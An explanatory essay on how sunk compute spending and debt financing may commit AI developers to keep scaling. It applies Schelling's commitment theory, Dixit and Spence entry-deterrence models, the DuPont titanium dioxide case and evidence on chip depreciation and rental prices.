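# Sunk compute investment and debt financing as commitments to keep scaling AI

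## What it means to commit by spending money

In the theory of strategy, someone makes a commitment by giving up or worsening some of their own options to change what others expect and therefore do. The standard example is an army that burns the bridge behind it. While the bridge stands, the army can announce that it will fight, but an enemy who thinks it would rather run has good reason to keep advancing. Once the army burns the bridge, it can only fight, and the economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment* that the enemy then "has a new calculation to make."

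The reasoning that makes the army's threat to fight believable also extends to companies that build AI. AI developers and their suppliers have spent or promised trillions of dollars for chips and data centers, much of it borrowed. If a developer paused, meaning it stopped training more capable models but kept selling its existing ones, some of that equipment might sit idle while rent and interest still came due. According to this argument, that expense makes a promise to pause hard to believe.

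*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) defines commitment as a player reducing some of his own payoffs "visibly and irreversibly." One of the book's numerical games shows why a player would do this. The table below uses the numbers from that game, with labels from the bridge story. The enemy moves first, but the army's payoff is listed first in each cell.

| | Enemy advances | Enemy halts |
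|---|---|---|
| Army retreats | 2, 5 | 1, 0 |
| Army stands | 0, 1 | 5, 2 |

With the bridge intact, the enemy expects the army to retreat if he advances, because retreating would give it 2 and standing would give it 0. He would get 5 from advancing but only 2 from halting, since the army would stand if he halted. So he advances, and the army gets 2. Burning the bridge lowers both of the army's payoffs for retreating by 5, to −3 and −4. The army will now stand whatever the enemy does, so he would get 1 from advancing and 2 from halting. He halts, and the army gets 5. Burning the bridge made two of the army's possible outcomes worse and none better, but the army never incurs the penalty because it doesn't retreat.

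### Sunk, fixed and avoidable costs

Spending can commit a firm only if the firm cannot get the money back. A fixed cost stays the same however much a firm produces. An avoidable cost is one that the firm escapes if it stops the activity, and a sunk cost is one that it cannot recover. People often use "fixed" and "sunk" interchangeably. Wang and Yang (2001), in *Fixed and Sunk Costs Revisited*, attribute the confusion to inconsistent definitions of "fixed", and reserve "sunk" for the part of fixed cost that a firm has irrevocably committed. The Macmillan textbook chapter *Costs That Do Not Matter for Decision Making* uses a restaurant to show the difference. Rent on a long lease is sunk if the owner cannot sublet. Most of the cost of the ovens is not sunk, because another restaurant will buy them, but the cost of booths shaped like the inside of a spaceship almost certainly is.

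For an AI developer, the electricity for a training run is an avoidable cost. A data center lease is a fixed cost, and it is sunk only to the extent that nobody else would take it over. If the developer pays $10 billion for chips that it could resell for $6 billion, then $4 billion is sunk. *Are Sunk Costs a Barrier to Entry?* (Cabral and Ross, 2007) models a firm that pays K to enter a market and gets back (1 − s)K if it leaves, where s is the sunk share, or 0.4 in the chip example. A firm that would get most of its money back is easy to push out, but above a critical value of s in the model, the established firm stops trying to drive the newcomer away. In the better-known models of Spence and Dixit, the established firm instead sinks money in capacity to keep newcomers out.

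### Commitment, lock-in and the sunk-cost fallacy

A developer makes a strategic commitment when it signs a twenty-year lease and publicizes it so that a rival will drop its own plans. A developer can also become locked in without intending to, and without anyone else knowing. Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026) reports that Meta has lined up more than $800 billion in future spending, a bit under half of it for data center leases that have not started. Meta may have signed those leases simply because it wanted the computing power, but they could still make stopping expensive. Schelling's own example of an unplanned commitment is Quemoy, an island that Chinese Nationalist troops still happened to hold when the United States took on the defense of Formosa, now usually called Taiwan. The United States had never set out to defend Quemoy, yet by 1958 its official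 view was that giving the island up under duress would be too damaging.

A board commits the sunk-cost fallacy if it pays to finish a training run because $900 million has already gone into it, even though a rival has just released a better and cheaper model. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students a similar question about an airline company developing a plane that radar cannot detect, after a competitor had brought out a better one. When the project was 90% complete, 41 of 48 students would spend the last tenth of the budget to finish it, but only 10 of 60 would start the project when nothing had been spent. Some of that gap may be sensible, since a nearly finished project is cheaper to complete. No version of the question held constant both the money still needed and the quality of the finished plane.

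In a cleaner experiment, Arkes and Blumer gave discounts to randomly chosen buyers of theater season tickets. Those who paid full price used more tickets over the first five plays, an average of 4.1 against 3.3, but there was no significant difference over the last five. Data centers are very different from theater tickets, but if the sunk cost fallacy fades within a season, it would be a poor reason to expect a company to keep building for years.

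These cases look much alike from outside. Schelling conceded that an observer can seldom be sure whether someone is using a visible tactic by calculation, by intuition or by accident. Evidence that spending binds a developer is therefore not evidence that the developer intended it to, and neither the binding nor the intent is evidence that rivals or governments act as if the developer is bound.

### When a past payment changes the decision

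Sunk money is gone whatever a firm does next, so it is not obvious why it should affect a rational firm's decisions. For example, a developer might be deciding whether to continue or pause for a year. R is its revenue and A is its avoidable cost, with subscript 1 for continuing and 0 for pausing. F is the rent, interest and minimum payments due in either case.

- Continuing yields R₁ − A₁ − F.
- Pausing yields R₀ − A₀ − F.

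Continuing is more profitable if R₁ − A₁ is larger than R₀ − A₀. F cancels out, whatever its size. R₀ is well above zero because a paused developer still sells its existing models.

F matters again when the developer cannot pay it. Suppose that continuing would bring in $100 billion this year at an avoidable cost of $60 billion, leaving $40 billion before F is paid. Pausing would bring in $50 billion at an avoidable cost of $20 billion, leaving $30 billion. Suppose the developer also expects further training to cost it $25 billion in later years through accidents and lawsuits. Counting those losses, pausing is better by $15 billion. If F is $20 billion, the developer can pay it in either case and should pause. If F is $35 billion, the developer would be $5 billion short this year if it paused but would have $5 billion to spare if it continued. Pausing is still the better choice if a lender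 covers the gap, but if lenders refuse, the developer has to keep training or go bankrupt.

In *Fixed costs matter even when the costs are sunk*, Mendys and Westbrock argue that sunk fixed costs can affect a firm's prices. They consider a firm that would earn most over its lifetime by charging little now to win customers, but would go bankrupt if it made a loss in the current period. When its fixed costs jump, the firm is right to raise its price, giving up later profit in order to survive.

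Past spending can also lower the avoidable cost of continuing. Before a firm builds capacity, each extra unit of output costs it the capacity plus the running expenses; afterwards, it costs only the running expenses. *Tirole (1988) Chapter 8*, Hanazawa's (2023) slides on Jean Tirole's industrial economics textbook, gives this as the reason capacity has value as a commitment. The Macmillan chapter uses the film *Waterworld* as an example. Late in filming, Universal had sunk $140 million, needed $35 million more to finish, and expected $150 million in revenue. At those figures the film would lose money overall, but finishing it would leave the studio $115 million better off than stopping.

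A developer that already has its chips makes a similar calculation before each training run. The chips lower the avoidable cost of training, but they also lower the avoidable cost of pausing, because they can run existing models for paying customers instead. They favor training only if they are worth more for training than for serving those customers.

*Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) adds information and reputation to the reasons a rational person might respond to sunk costs. Both affect the revenue and avoidable cost in the comparison above. For example, a developer that abandons a half-built site may find customers and lenders warier the next time.

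Schelling also saw a weakness in commitments made by contract. The penalty is usually a transfer, and whoever would receive it may be open to a deal. He imagined a house buyer who commits himself by betting a third party that he will not pay more than a certain price. The seller can then bargain with the third party to call off the bet. Similarly, a landlord or lender might agree to wait for a late payment if they would lose more from the developer's bankruptcy. Schelling added that the buyer could make such a deal harder by betting with many people, since it might cost too much to bring them all into the negotiation. On that logic, a bond issue with thousands of holders binds a developer more tightly than a loan from one bank.

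### Three test cases

If an army burns the bridge behind it where the enemy cannot see, it has locked itself in but has not made a strategic commitment. The enemy still expects it to retreat, so the enemy advances, and they fight the battle that burning the bridge was meant to prevent. A developer that keeps its contracts secret is in the same position toward its rivals. Schelling described a related trap in which two parties bargain by letter, and each signs a binding position before the other's letter arrives. Both are then stuck with incompatible demands. Two developers could fall into this trap if they order capacity in the same quarter, each hoping to discourage the other.

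When a company pays for a data center entirely with its shareholders' money, the part of the price it could not recover by selling is sunk, just as if it had borrowed. But no lender can demand repayment, so this spending cannot bankrupt a company that pauses. Any pull toward more training must come from the lower cost of continuing. How a company pays therefore matters as well as how much, and the big spenders differ widely in their cash and debt. At the end of 2025, Alphabet held $126.8 billion in cash against $46.5 billion of long-term debt, while Oracle had borrowed about $124 billion and had a credit rating two steps above junk, according to *Google, Meta and the AI 'hyperscalers' are on a $1 trillion borrowing binge* (Gerut, 2026).

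A developer that rents compute by the month, and can cancel monthly, has committed to almost nothing. In Hanazawa's slides, a machine on a one-month rental is a fixed cost, and one that the firm cannot get rid of is a sunk cost. When a developer rents, the owner of the machines bears the sunk cost. The owner is better off accepting any rent above its running costs than leaving the machines idle, so it may offer a discount to keep a developer that wants to stop.

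### The scale of the spending

By the end of October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that Stanciuc reported. Leases that had not yet begun made up $1.3 trillion and other orders $1.9 trillion. Alphabet alone accounted for over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its total a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, put five technology giants' infrastructure spending for 2026 at up to $828 billion. Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, reported that the industry had already spent more than $1 trillion by July. The $3 trillion total is rough, since it mixes short-term orders with leases of up to 30 years and includes some consumer hardware and content deals but leaves out existing leases and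 debt, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 noted in *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). These commitments are contractual promises, and the total does not show how much the companies could cancel, sublet or resell. Gerut found in March that operating cash was paying for much of the construction, although the same five companies had sold about $121 billion of bonds in 2025, three times as much as in 2020. By October the spending had pushed both Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were paying out more on operations and investment than they took in.

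### The argument, premise by premise

Put in full, the case that this spending commits developers to keep scaling runs as follows.

1. Sunk capacity can bind a firm, by giving it reasons to carry on that a firm starting afresh would not have.
2. AI computing equipment is sunk enough, and lasts long enough, to have this effect.
3. Rivals who see the capacity give way, and build less or later than they otherwise would.
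4. A developer that pauses still owes large sums under its leases, supply contracts and loans, and may owe some of them sooner.
5. Debt strengthens the effect, because a firm that misses a payment can lose control to its lenders.
6. The developer could not absorb the loss from its own cash or from new investors.
7. Governments hesitate to order a pause, because the losses would reach lenders, suppliers and the wider economy.
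8. Promises to pause therefore lose credibility.

The conclusion can hold even if some of these premises fail. A developer that could not pay its bills while paused is bound to keep scaling even if its rivals ignore its data centers. If they respond by building more, it has given up its ability to retreat and gained nothing. Rivals can also give way by colluding with the company that made the investment. Cabral and Ross describe how Archer Daniels Midland decided in 1989 to enter the market for lysine, an amino acid, and built a plant three times as large as any other in the world. It used the spare capacity to persuade its rivals to join a price-fixing agreement, which the US Justice Department later prosecuted.

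If a company has enough cash to meet its payments, its contracts and debt add little to the argument that it is committed to scaling. That argument then depends almost entirely on whether the company's equipment makes further training cheap. The credibility of a particular developer's promises, such as Anthropic's, therefore depends more on its own obligations than on the industry's total.

The idea that governments won't stop an industry once it has built enough is older than the AI boom. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who planned in 1981 to get more plants under construction before the anti-nuclear movement knew about them. By the time protesters challenged the licenses, he said, "we'll have a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground," and nobody in their right mind would stop the industry. Arkes and Blumer called that reasoning irrational because the concrete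 is a sunk cost. But a government can have other reasons to let construction continue. A nearly finished plant is cheap to complete, and a government that stops one may have to deal with whoever lent the money.

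## How capacity already paid for can deter a rival

In 1977 the economist Michael Spence proposed that an established firm could keep competitors out of its market by building more capacity than it needed. The extra capacity would stand idle unless a rival entered. The firm would then produce at full capacity, the price would fall, and the rival would lose money. Rivals who foresaw this would stay out, so the firm would never have to carry out the threat.

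Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (final version 1980), asked what the established firm would do once a newcomer had entered. Spence had assumed that it would run at full capacity. Allen, Deneckere and colleagues (1994), in *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry*, note that this assumption suits a market with many competitors, so it is an odd fit for one established firm facing one newcomer. Such a firm would choose the most profitable output after entry. If that was less than its full capacity, the unused capacity would give the newcomer no reason to stay out.

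### A worked example

Suppose the price of a product, in dollars, is 100 minus the number of units that all firms sell. Building the capacity for one unit costs $30, and running it costs another $10. If two firms choose capacity and output at the same time, each makes 20 units. The price is $60, so each earns $20 a unit, or $400. Neither firm can earn more by changing only its own output. At 19 or 21 units, for example, it would earn $399.

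*Entry Deterrence and Predation*, lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business, divides Dixit's game into three stages. One firm, the incumbent, first chooses its capacity. Its rival then decides whether to enter, and finally the firms in the market choose their output. The incumbent can still add capacity in the last stage but cannot reduce it.

If the incumbent makes q₁ units, the rival earns most by making (60 − q₁)/2. So if the incumbent builds 30 units and the rival expects it to use them all, the rival makes 15. The price is $55, and the incumbent earns $450 instead of $400.

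The rival is right to expect the incumbent to run all 30 units of capacity. The incumbent has already paid for that capacity, so its avoidable cost is only $10 a unit and its best output is (90 − q₂)/2, where q₂ is the rival's output. If the rival makes 15 units, the incumbent's best output is 37.5, which is more than it can make, so it runs at full capacity. It doesn't build more because each extra unit would cost the full $40, and at that cost it would want only 22.5 units in total. If it had announced 30 units but built nothing, it would face the $40 cost on every unit, and both firms would go back to making 20.

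The incumbent cannot credibly threaten to produce more than 40 units. If it builds capacity for 50 and the rival enters anyway, the incumbent's best output is 40 and the rival's is 10. Ten units of the incumbent's capacity then stand idle, so a rival who can work this out treats a capacity of 50 the same as 40.

| Capacity built | Used if rival enters | Rival's output | Incumbent earns if rival enters | Rival earns, before any entry cost | Incumbent earns if rival stays out |
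|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | $400 | $400 | $900* |
| 30 | 30 | 15 | $450 | $225 | $900 |
| 36 | 36 | 12 | $432 | $144 | $864 |
| 40 | 40 | 10 | $400 | $100 | $800 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | $100 | $100 | $525 |

*After adding ten more units.

Suppose also that the rival must pay $144 to enter, whatever it then produces. If the incumbent has 36 units, the rival would earn exactly $144 before that cost, so it gains nothing by entering and stays out. The incumbent then sells 36 units at $64 and earns $864. With no potential rival, it would build 30 units and earn $900, so deterrence costs it $36. Letting the rival in would cost it at least $450.

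Extra capacity deters the rival only if its entry cost is at least $100 but less than $225. At $225 or more, the rival would stay out even if the incumbent built the 30 units an ordinary monopolist would. Below $100, no credible capacity keeps the rival out, so the incumbent does best to build 30 units and share the market.

Spence's idle plant would appear if entry cost, say, $25. A rival who believed the incumbent would run all of a 50-unit plant would stay out. The incumbent would then sell 45 units, leave five idle and earn $525, more than the $450 it would earn from sharing the market. But if the rival ignores the threat to run the full plant, each firm earns $100, which is four times the rival's entry cost. Dixit's earlier paper *A Model Of Duopoly Suggesting A Theory Of Entry Barriers* still allowed an incumbent to back up a threat with idle capacity, but in the later model the incumbent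 never holds any. A new competitor reduces what the incumbent can earn from extra output, so plant that wasn't worth running before entry isn't worth running afterwards.

### What the capacity has to be like

Building early deters the rival only if most of the building cost is sunk. If the incumbent could sell unwanted capacity for the full $30, its avoidable cost would be $40 again and building early would achieve nothing. If a share s of the building cost is sunk, the largest credible capacity in this example is 20 + 20s units. With a sunk share of 0.4, as for the chips in the earlier illustration, that is only 28 units. Keeping the rival out takes 36 units, so at least four-fifths of the cost must be sunk.

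The rival also has to see the capacity in time. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare compare three cases: a rival that sees the investment before it decides whether to enter, one that sees it just after entering, and one that never sees it. A rival that never sees it has no reason to change its output from 20 units. If the incumbent builds 30 anyway, the price drops to $50 and the incumbent earns $300, which is $100 less than if it had never tried to lead. A rival that sees the capacity just after paying to enter will produce less, but it is already in the market, so the incumbent can no longer deter it and would earn less from 36 units than from 30 units.

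A rival may also be willing to wait for the incumbent's capacity to wear out. If that happens quickly, as it may with AI chips, the incumbent must soon decide whether to pay for the capacity again. The economists Curtis Eaton and Richard Lipsey analyzed this weakness in 1980.

Finally, the spending has to make later production cheaper. An incumbent that spends $900 on a head office has sunk as much money as one that builds 30 units of plant. But each unit it makes still costs it $40, so its rival has no reason to make fewer than 20 units. Holt and Scheffman (1988), in *Strategic Business Behavior and Antitrust*, define strategic behavior as action that changes a firm's own best responses, or its rivals', in a later period. The head office changes neither, so it isn't strategic by that definition.

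### Idle plant, cheap exit and the cost of staying open

Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer showed in 1985 that idle capacity can be a credible threat after all if demand has a different shape. Suppose a monopolist with a running cost of $1 per unit sells ten units at $10 each, and selling one more would cut the price by 90 cents. It would gain roughly $10 on the extra unit and lose $9 on the others, which would only cover the running cost, so it stops at ten. A rival then enters and the price falls to $6, where another unit would lower it by only 30 cents. If the incumbent still sells ten units, one more would now add about $3 to its revenue, which is more than the running cost, so it starts up its idle plant. This happens only if the demand curve is much flatter at the price that follows entry, so it never happens with the straight-line demand of the worked example.

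Allen and colleagues give another reason for an incumbent to hold idle capacity. In their model, firms compete on price and can't add capacity quickly after entry. The incumbent leaves some capacity idle when the rival undercuts it, but uses that capacity when its own price is lower. That possibility reduces what the rival can expect to earn. They also find that sinking money into capacity early gains the incumbent nothing if the firms sell differentiated products, compete on price and can expand at once. The incumbent would then like to commit to being small, so that the rival has less reason to cut prices, but it can't, because everyone knows it could expand later. AI developers sell differentiated products and compete partly on price, but they can't build data centers quickly, so neither result applies directly to them.

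An incumbent may also prefer to leave part of its market. Judd (1985), in *Credible Spatial Preemption*, considered firms that try to crowd out rivals by offering many products. If a company owns both coffee shops in a small town and a rival opens beside one of them, the price war there also draws customers away from the company's other shop. If closing is cheap, the company may do best to shut the contested shop, and a rival who expects this will enter. In Judd's model, preemption is less likely to preserve a monopoly when exit is cheap, when the products are close substitutes and when competition between sellers of the same product is intense. Murooka (2013), in *A note on credible spatial preemption in an entry–exit game*, replied that Judd's result depends on having only two locations. An incumbent with enough shops can credibly keep a rival out when customers are spread around a circle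 and transport costs rise in proportion to distance.

Ramey (1996), in *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction*, added a fixed cost that a firm can avoid only by closing, and found that the advantage can then pass to the newcomer. In the worked example, suppose that each firm must pay $640 to stay open. The incumbent has its 36 units of capacity, and the rival enters with 40. If both stayed, each would make 30 units and the rival would lose more than $1,000, including what it paid to build and enter. The rival would therefore build such a large plant only if it expected to have the market to itself. If the rival runs all 40 units, the incumbent can earn at most $625 before paying the $640, so it closes. The rival, now alone, comes out $16 ahead. Ramey found that an incumbent usually has to start with less capacity to prevent this, and less still as the cost of staying open rises.

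### What companies have done

Economists have looked hardest for this behavior in the chemical industry, where plants are large and specialized. *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry* (Lieberman, 1987) examined 38 chemical product industries, using statistical models of when firms invest as well as individual cases. It found that established firms rarely built excess capacity in advance to keep others out, and generally invested much as new entrants did. This result counts more heavily against Spence's model than against Dixit's, because an incumbent in Dixit's model runs its whole plant and so is hard to tell apart from any other busy firm.

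*Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries* (Lieberman, 1987) covered 39 chemical products and found that incumbents in concentrated industries invested faster after a newcomer entered but slowed down when another incumbent expanded. Incumbents in less concentrated industries did not distinguish between the two. *Investment and Coordination in Oligopolistic Industries* (Gilbert and Lieberman, 1987) found that when one firm invested, its rivals became less likely to expand, but only for a time. Firms didn't gain lasting market share this way. They seem to have taken turns investing, which helped them avoid all building at once.

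The clearest sign of deterrence comes from a study of American drive-in movie theaters between 1945 and 1957, which Compass Lexecon's *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* (2026) summarizes. The study found that preemptive entry was most likely in markets of intermediate size. The worked example shows the same pattern if the entry cost stays at $144 and the 100 in the price formula is changed to make the market smaller or larger. At 88 or below, the rival stays out without any extra effort from the incumbent. Above 106, no credible capacity will keep it out. If the AI market becomes as large as its investors hope, it may be far too large for one firm's data centers to keep rivals out.

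Racing to enter first can also waste the profits a firm hopes to protect. Bollinger, Doraszelski and colleagues (2024), in *The timing and location of entry in growing markets*, modeled firms that choose when and where to enter, in a model that doesn't fix in advance which firm leads. Each firm fears that another will move first, so it enters too early, and much of the profit disappears. Their data on gas stations, restaurants and hotels in isolated markets fit that prediction.

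### DuPont's titanium dioxide plant

An antitrust ruling in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (1980) documents one company's internal reasoning in much more detail. It concerns DuPont's plan to expand its business in titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint and paper. Around 1970, the ore that some competitors used rose sharply in price, and new pollution rules raised costs for others. Only DuPont had a process that worked on cheaper ore. Its pigment cost about 16 cents a pound to make, compared with about 21 cents for its competitors.

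In 1972 DuPont decided to expand fast enough to supply all the expected growth in demand. An internal task force predicted that its share of the US market would rise from 30% to 56% by 1980, and perhaps to 65% by 1985. In July 1974 the company announced plans for a new plant at De Lisle, Mississippi.

A recession followed, and in 1975 DuPont's executive committee reconsidered the De Lisle plant. The plant's announcement had discouraged competitors from expanding, and the task force worried that canceling it would leave customers short and give DuPont "an image of having forestalled competitive expansions on a false premise." The committee went ahead. By late 1977 DuPont had spent $142 million on De Lisle, and the FTC accepted those sunk costs, together with customers' expectations, as legitimate reasons to finish the plant even if it might then lie dormant for a year. DuPont soon dropped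 its plans for a larger second production line, which it had never formally announced. Publicity seems to have made the first line harder to abandon, although DuPont had also spent the money on that line.

We can't tell from this record how much the prospect of De Lisle, which was not due to open until 1979, discouraged competitors from building. No competitor added new capacity after 1970, and DuPont's share reached 42% in 1977, which is consistent with the strategy working. But competitors had other reasons not to build. Total demand didn't grow between 1972 and 1977. DuPont estimated that its competitors were earning returns of only 3% to 12% on their investment in 1972, while it earned 29%. It also refused to match some of their price increases, which left them with less money for expansion.

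The FTC dismissed the complaint in October 1980, finding that the expansion was consistent with DuPont's lower costs, its demand forecasts and the efficiency of large plants. It decided that Spence's article didn't apply, because DuPont had not built excess capacity to hold in reserve. That distinction matters little in Dixit's model, because the incumbent with 36 units uses all of them and the rival still stays out.

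### From deterring entry to refusing to pause

In Dixit's model, an incumbent wants to keep a newcomer out, but the large AI developers already compete with one another and have each sunk money of their own. One developer's capacity could at most persuade the others to build less or later, and they may build more instead. To explain a refusal to pause, Dixit's model also needs a different final stage, in which developers choose between training a more capable AI system and selling the ones they have.

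That second option changes the value of the equipment. A paused developer's chips can still serve customers, whereas a unit the incumbent doesn't use in the worked example earns nothing. Suppose each idle unit in the example could earn $25 elsewhere. Using it against the rival would then cost $35, including the forgone $25, and the largest credible capacity would fall from 40 units to about 23, even though the incumbent still couldn't recover any of what it paid to build.

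An incumbent gains when others expect it to keep producing, but a developer may also want a mutual pause, in which case it gains when others expect it to stop. Suppose two developers agree to pause for a year, each on condition that the other does. Each would earn $50 billion from its existing models if both paused, but a developer that broke the agreement while the other kept it would earn $70 billion.

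- If it still had to buy $30 billion of computing power for the training, breaking the agreement would leave it with $40 billion, so it would keep its word.
- If it had already paid for the computing power, and the chips would sit idle during a pause, it would compare $70 billion with $50 billion and break the agreement.
- If it could use those chips to earn another $25 billion from existing customers, pausing would bring in $75 billion, and it would keep its word again.

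The argument about AI spending depends on the middle case. Suppose each developer would earn $45 billion if both kept training, but only $30 billion if it paused alone. Both then train, and each ends up $5 billion worse off than if they could have trusted each other to pause. As in Dixit's model, their capacity has made them compete more aggressively, but here neither benefits.

Judd's point about exit also applies to a pause in AI development. The company with two coffee shops closed one to protect the other. A developer's new model takes customers from its old ones, so if rivals also paused, the old models would keep earning for longer. The more a developer's products compete with each other, the less it gives up by pausing.

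Rivals would also need more information than in the entry model, where a rival only has to see the incumbent's capacity because it can work out how the incumbent will use it. A data center full of chips could be used for training or for serving customers. To judge whether a developer is keeping a promise to pause, others would have to know what it is running, or know enough about its revenue to tell which use pays better.

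The model does not include debt. An incumbent that builds 50 units and fails to deter its rival has wasted money, but it can always pay its bills. The model therefore leaves out the pressure on a developer that has to keep training to avoid default.

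## How much of the spending on AI compute cannot be recovered

If a company could sell its data centers for what they cost, it would have no reason to keep training AI models just because it had built them. The amount it could recover varies by part. Land holds its value and other companies want grid connections, but more than half the money goes into computing equipment that becomes outdated within a few years.

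### What a data center costs, part by part

Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, priced a data center built around Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips. Each rack costs about $3 million, and its share of the land, building, power and cooling adds $1.5 million. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, found a similar split for a 200-megawatt training campus, where computing equipment makes up $5.6 billion of the $8.2 billion total.

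The table below combines their figures with useful lives from Van Nieuwerburgh's slides *Data Centers* (2026) and from a cost model by the research group Epoch AI. The shares come from two separate estimates and leave out some smaller items, so they don't add up to 100%. The last column is a rough judgment, since owners rarely sell these parts separately.

| Part | Share of cost | Useful life | What the owner could recover |
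|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 3% | Does not wear out | Most of the price |
| Building | 5% | About 14 years | Rent, if the design suits another tenant |
| Grid connection and substations | 5% | Decades | Much of the cost, where power is scarce |
| Electrical systems | 12% | 30–35 years | Depends on age |
| Cooling | 8% | About 14 years, or until new chips outgrow it | Little, except from a tenant with similar chips |
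| Networking | 10% | About 5 years | Little |
| AI servers | 48% | 4–6 years | Limited, and falling fast |

Epoch AI's model charges 13% of the cost of facilities and 24% of the cost of servers and networking each year, which implies lives of roughly 14 and five years respectively if capital costs 9% a year.

A site with power is easy to lease to a new tenant at the moment. A new grid connection takes four years on average, and Van Nieuwerburgh's slides show data center vacancy at a record low in March 2026. The cooling is harder to reuse. An ordinary server rack draws 5 to 10 kilowatts, a current AI rack draws around 100, and the next generation may draw 250, so a hall built to cool today's chips may need an expensive refit to hold the next ones.

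Some estimates assign a larger share of the cost to the long-lived parts. Bernstein analysts, cited in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, put mechanical and electrical systems at close to a third of the total. Their estimate includes generators and turbines, at about 6%, while Carpinelli and colleagues assume that the site buys its electricity.

Chips are difficult to sell in bulk. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that owners rarely move a rack once it is installed. Loan agreements also bar CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, three companies that rent out AI chips, from selling the servers in the ordinary course of business. In practice, owners recover their money by renting the chips out by the hour.

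### Why a commitment made of chips fades

*Exit Barriers are Entry Barriers* (Eaton and Lipsey, 1980) argued that capital keeps rivals out only while it lasts. Suppose a market has room for one plant, and a plant lasts ten years. A rival who builds a second plant loses $20 million a year while both operate, then makes $10 million a year once it operates alone.

If the incumbent's plant has four years left, the rival would lose $80 million and then make $60 million, so it stays out. If the plant has three years left, the rival would lose $60 million and then make $70 million, so it enters. The incumbent won't replace its plant after that, because it would be joining a market the rival already occupies. To keep its position, the incumbent has to buy a new plant while the old one still has four years left. Eaton and Lipsey called such capital "too soon replaced", meaning sooner than a firm would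 replace it just to keep costs down.

Chips lose value much faster than most plants. If they lose 30% a year, each year's value is 0.7 times the last:

| Years after purchase | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of $100 of chips | $100 | $70 | $49 | $34 | $24 | $17 |

A developer would have to buy another $30 worth of chips every year to keep its stock worth $100. Over five years it would spend $150, more than it paid at the start, and it could skip any or all of those purchases. If it bought no chips during a two-year pause, it would lose half of whatever advantage its chips had given it.

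Rapid aging reduces how much a developer can recover from its chips, but it also reduces how much those chips commit the developer to further scaling. After five years, the developer can recover at most $17 of the $100 it spent, and the equipment left to influence its next decision is also worth only $17. Chips alone can therefore hardly satisfy the premise that AI equipment is both sunk and lasting.

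Suppose servers and other computing equipment account for $67 of every $100 spent on a data center, as Carpinelli and colleagues estimate. After two years, that equipment is worth $33. If another tenant takes over everything else at full value, the owner has lost $34. If nobody wants the site and the owner can sell only the land and the computing equipment, the loss is about $64. In both cases, $34 of the loss comes from the equipment aging, which the owner bears whether or not it pauses.

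### The dispute over how long chips last

The 30% figure is only an illustration, and company accounts assume a slower decline. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle commonly used to spread the cost of a server over three or four years. They now use five or six, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026). Assuming a longer life lowers the annual expense and raises reported profit. In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry called the practice a common type of fraud, and estimated that the industry would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

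Under accounting rules, an asset's assumed life depends on how long the company itself expects to use it, so two companies can assume different lives for similar servers. In early 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some equipment from six years to five because AI was advancing quickly, while Meta raised its own assumption to five and a half. Amazon also recorded about $920 million in charges, largely for equipment it had decided to retire early. A company that assumes too long a life will eventually have to report a similar loss, which gives it some reason to be realistic.

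The chips seldom break. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reports that Google Cloud shut down its last P100 chips nine years after their launch, and that Microsoft's cloud retired the V100 after eight. The supercomputing center NCSA replaced fewer than 1% of its Nvidia A100 and H100 chips a year. A widely repeated failure rate of 9% comes from a training run at Meta and counts interruptions to the run rather than chips replaced.

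But a chip that still works may be worth little. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, distinguishes several values that people in this debate tend to confuse. Exit value is what a buyer would pay for the chip today, which limits how much a developer could recover. Value in use is what the chip will earn in the developer's business. Replacement value is what it would cost to buy the same computing capability now, which can fall quickly even if the old chip runs as well as before.

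A developer has the most reason to keep chips that are worth far more in use than they would sell for. Company accounts don't measure that gap. Investors can see from an assumed six-year life how the company spreads the chips' cost over time, but not what the chips would sell for or what they earn.

Rents are better evidence, although the market is young and prices move a lot. In mid-October 2026, renters paid $2.74 an hour for the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). At $2.74, a chip in constant use brings in about $24,000 a year. The newer B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in late November, more than three times the H100's October transaction price (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). H100 rents also rose that week.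 These prices suggest that old chips keep their value well during a shortage, but we can't tell from them what would happen in a glut.

High rents also let an owner recover its money long before the chips are obsolete. Using prices from October 2025, Carpinelli and colleagues found that a GB200 rack would bring in $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. The rack costs $4.5 million to install, including its share of the site's cost, and $190,000 a year to run, so it would pay for itself in about a year. The actual payback time is probably longer, because the calculation leaves out idle time and the discounts that large customers get on long contracts.

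The annual cost of a data center depends heavily on how long its computing equipment is assumed to last. Epoch AI puts the cost of a one-gigawatt site at about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

### Money spent, owed and announced

Only money that a company has already spent can be sunk. Money it owes under a binding contract may be just as firmly committed, unless the company can renegotiate or transfer the contract. If a company has only announced a plan, it can withdraw it with little consequence beyond some embarrassment.

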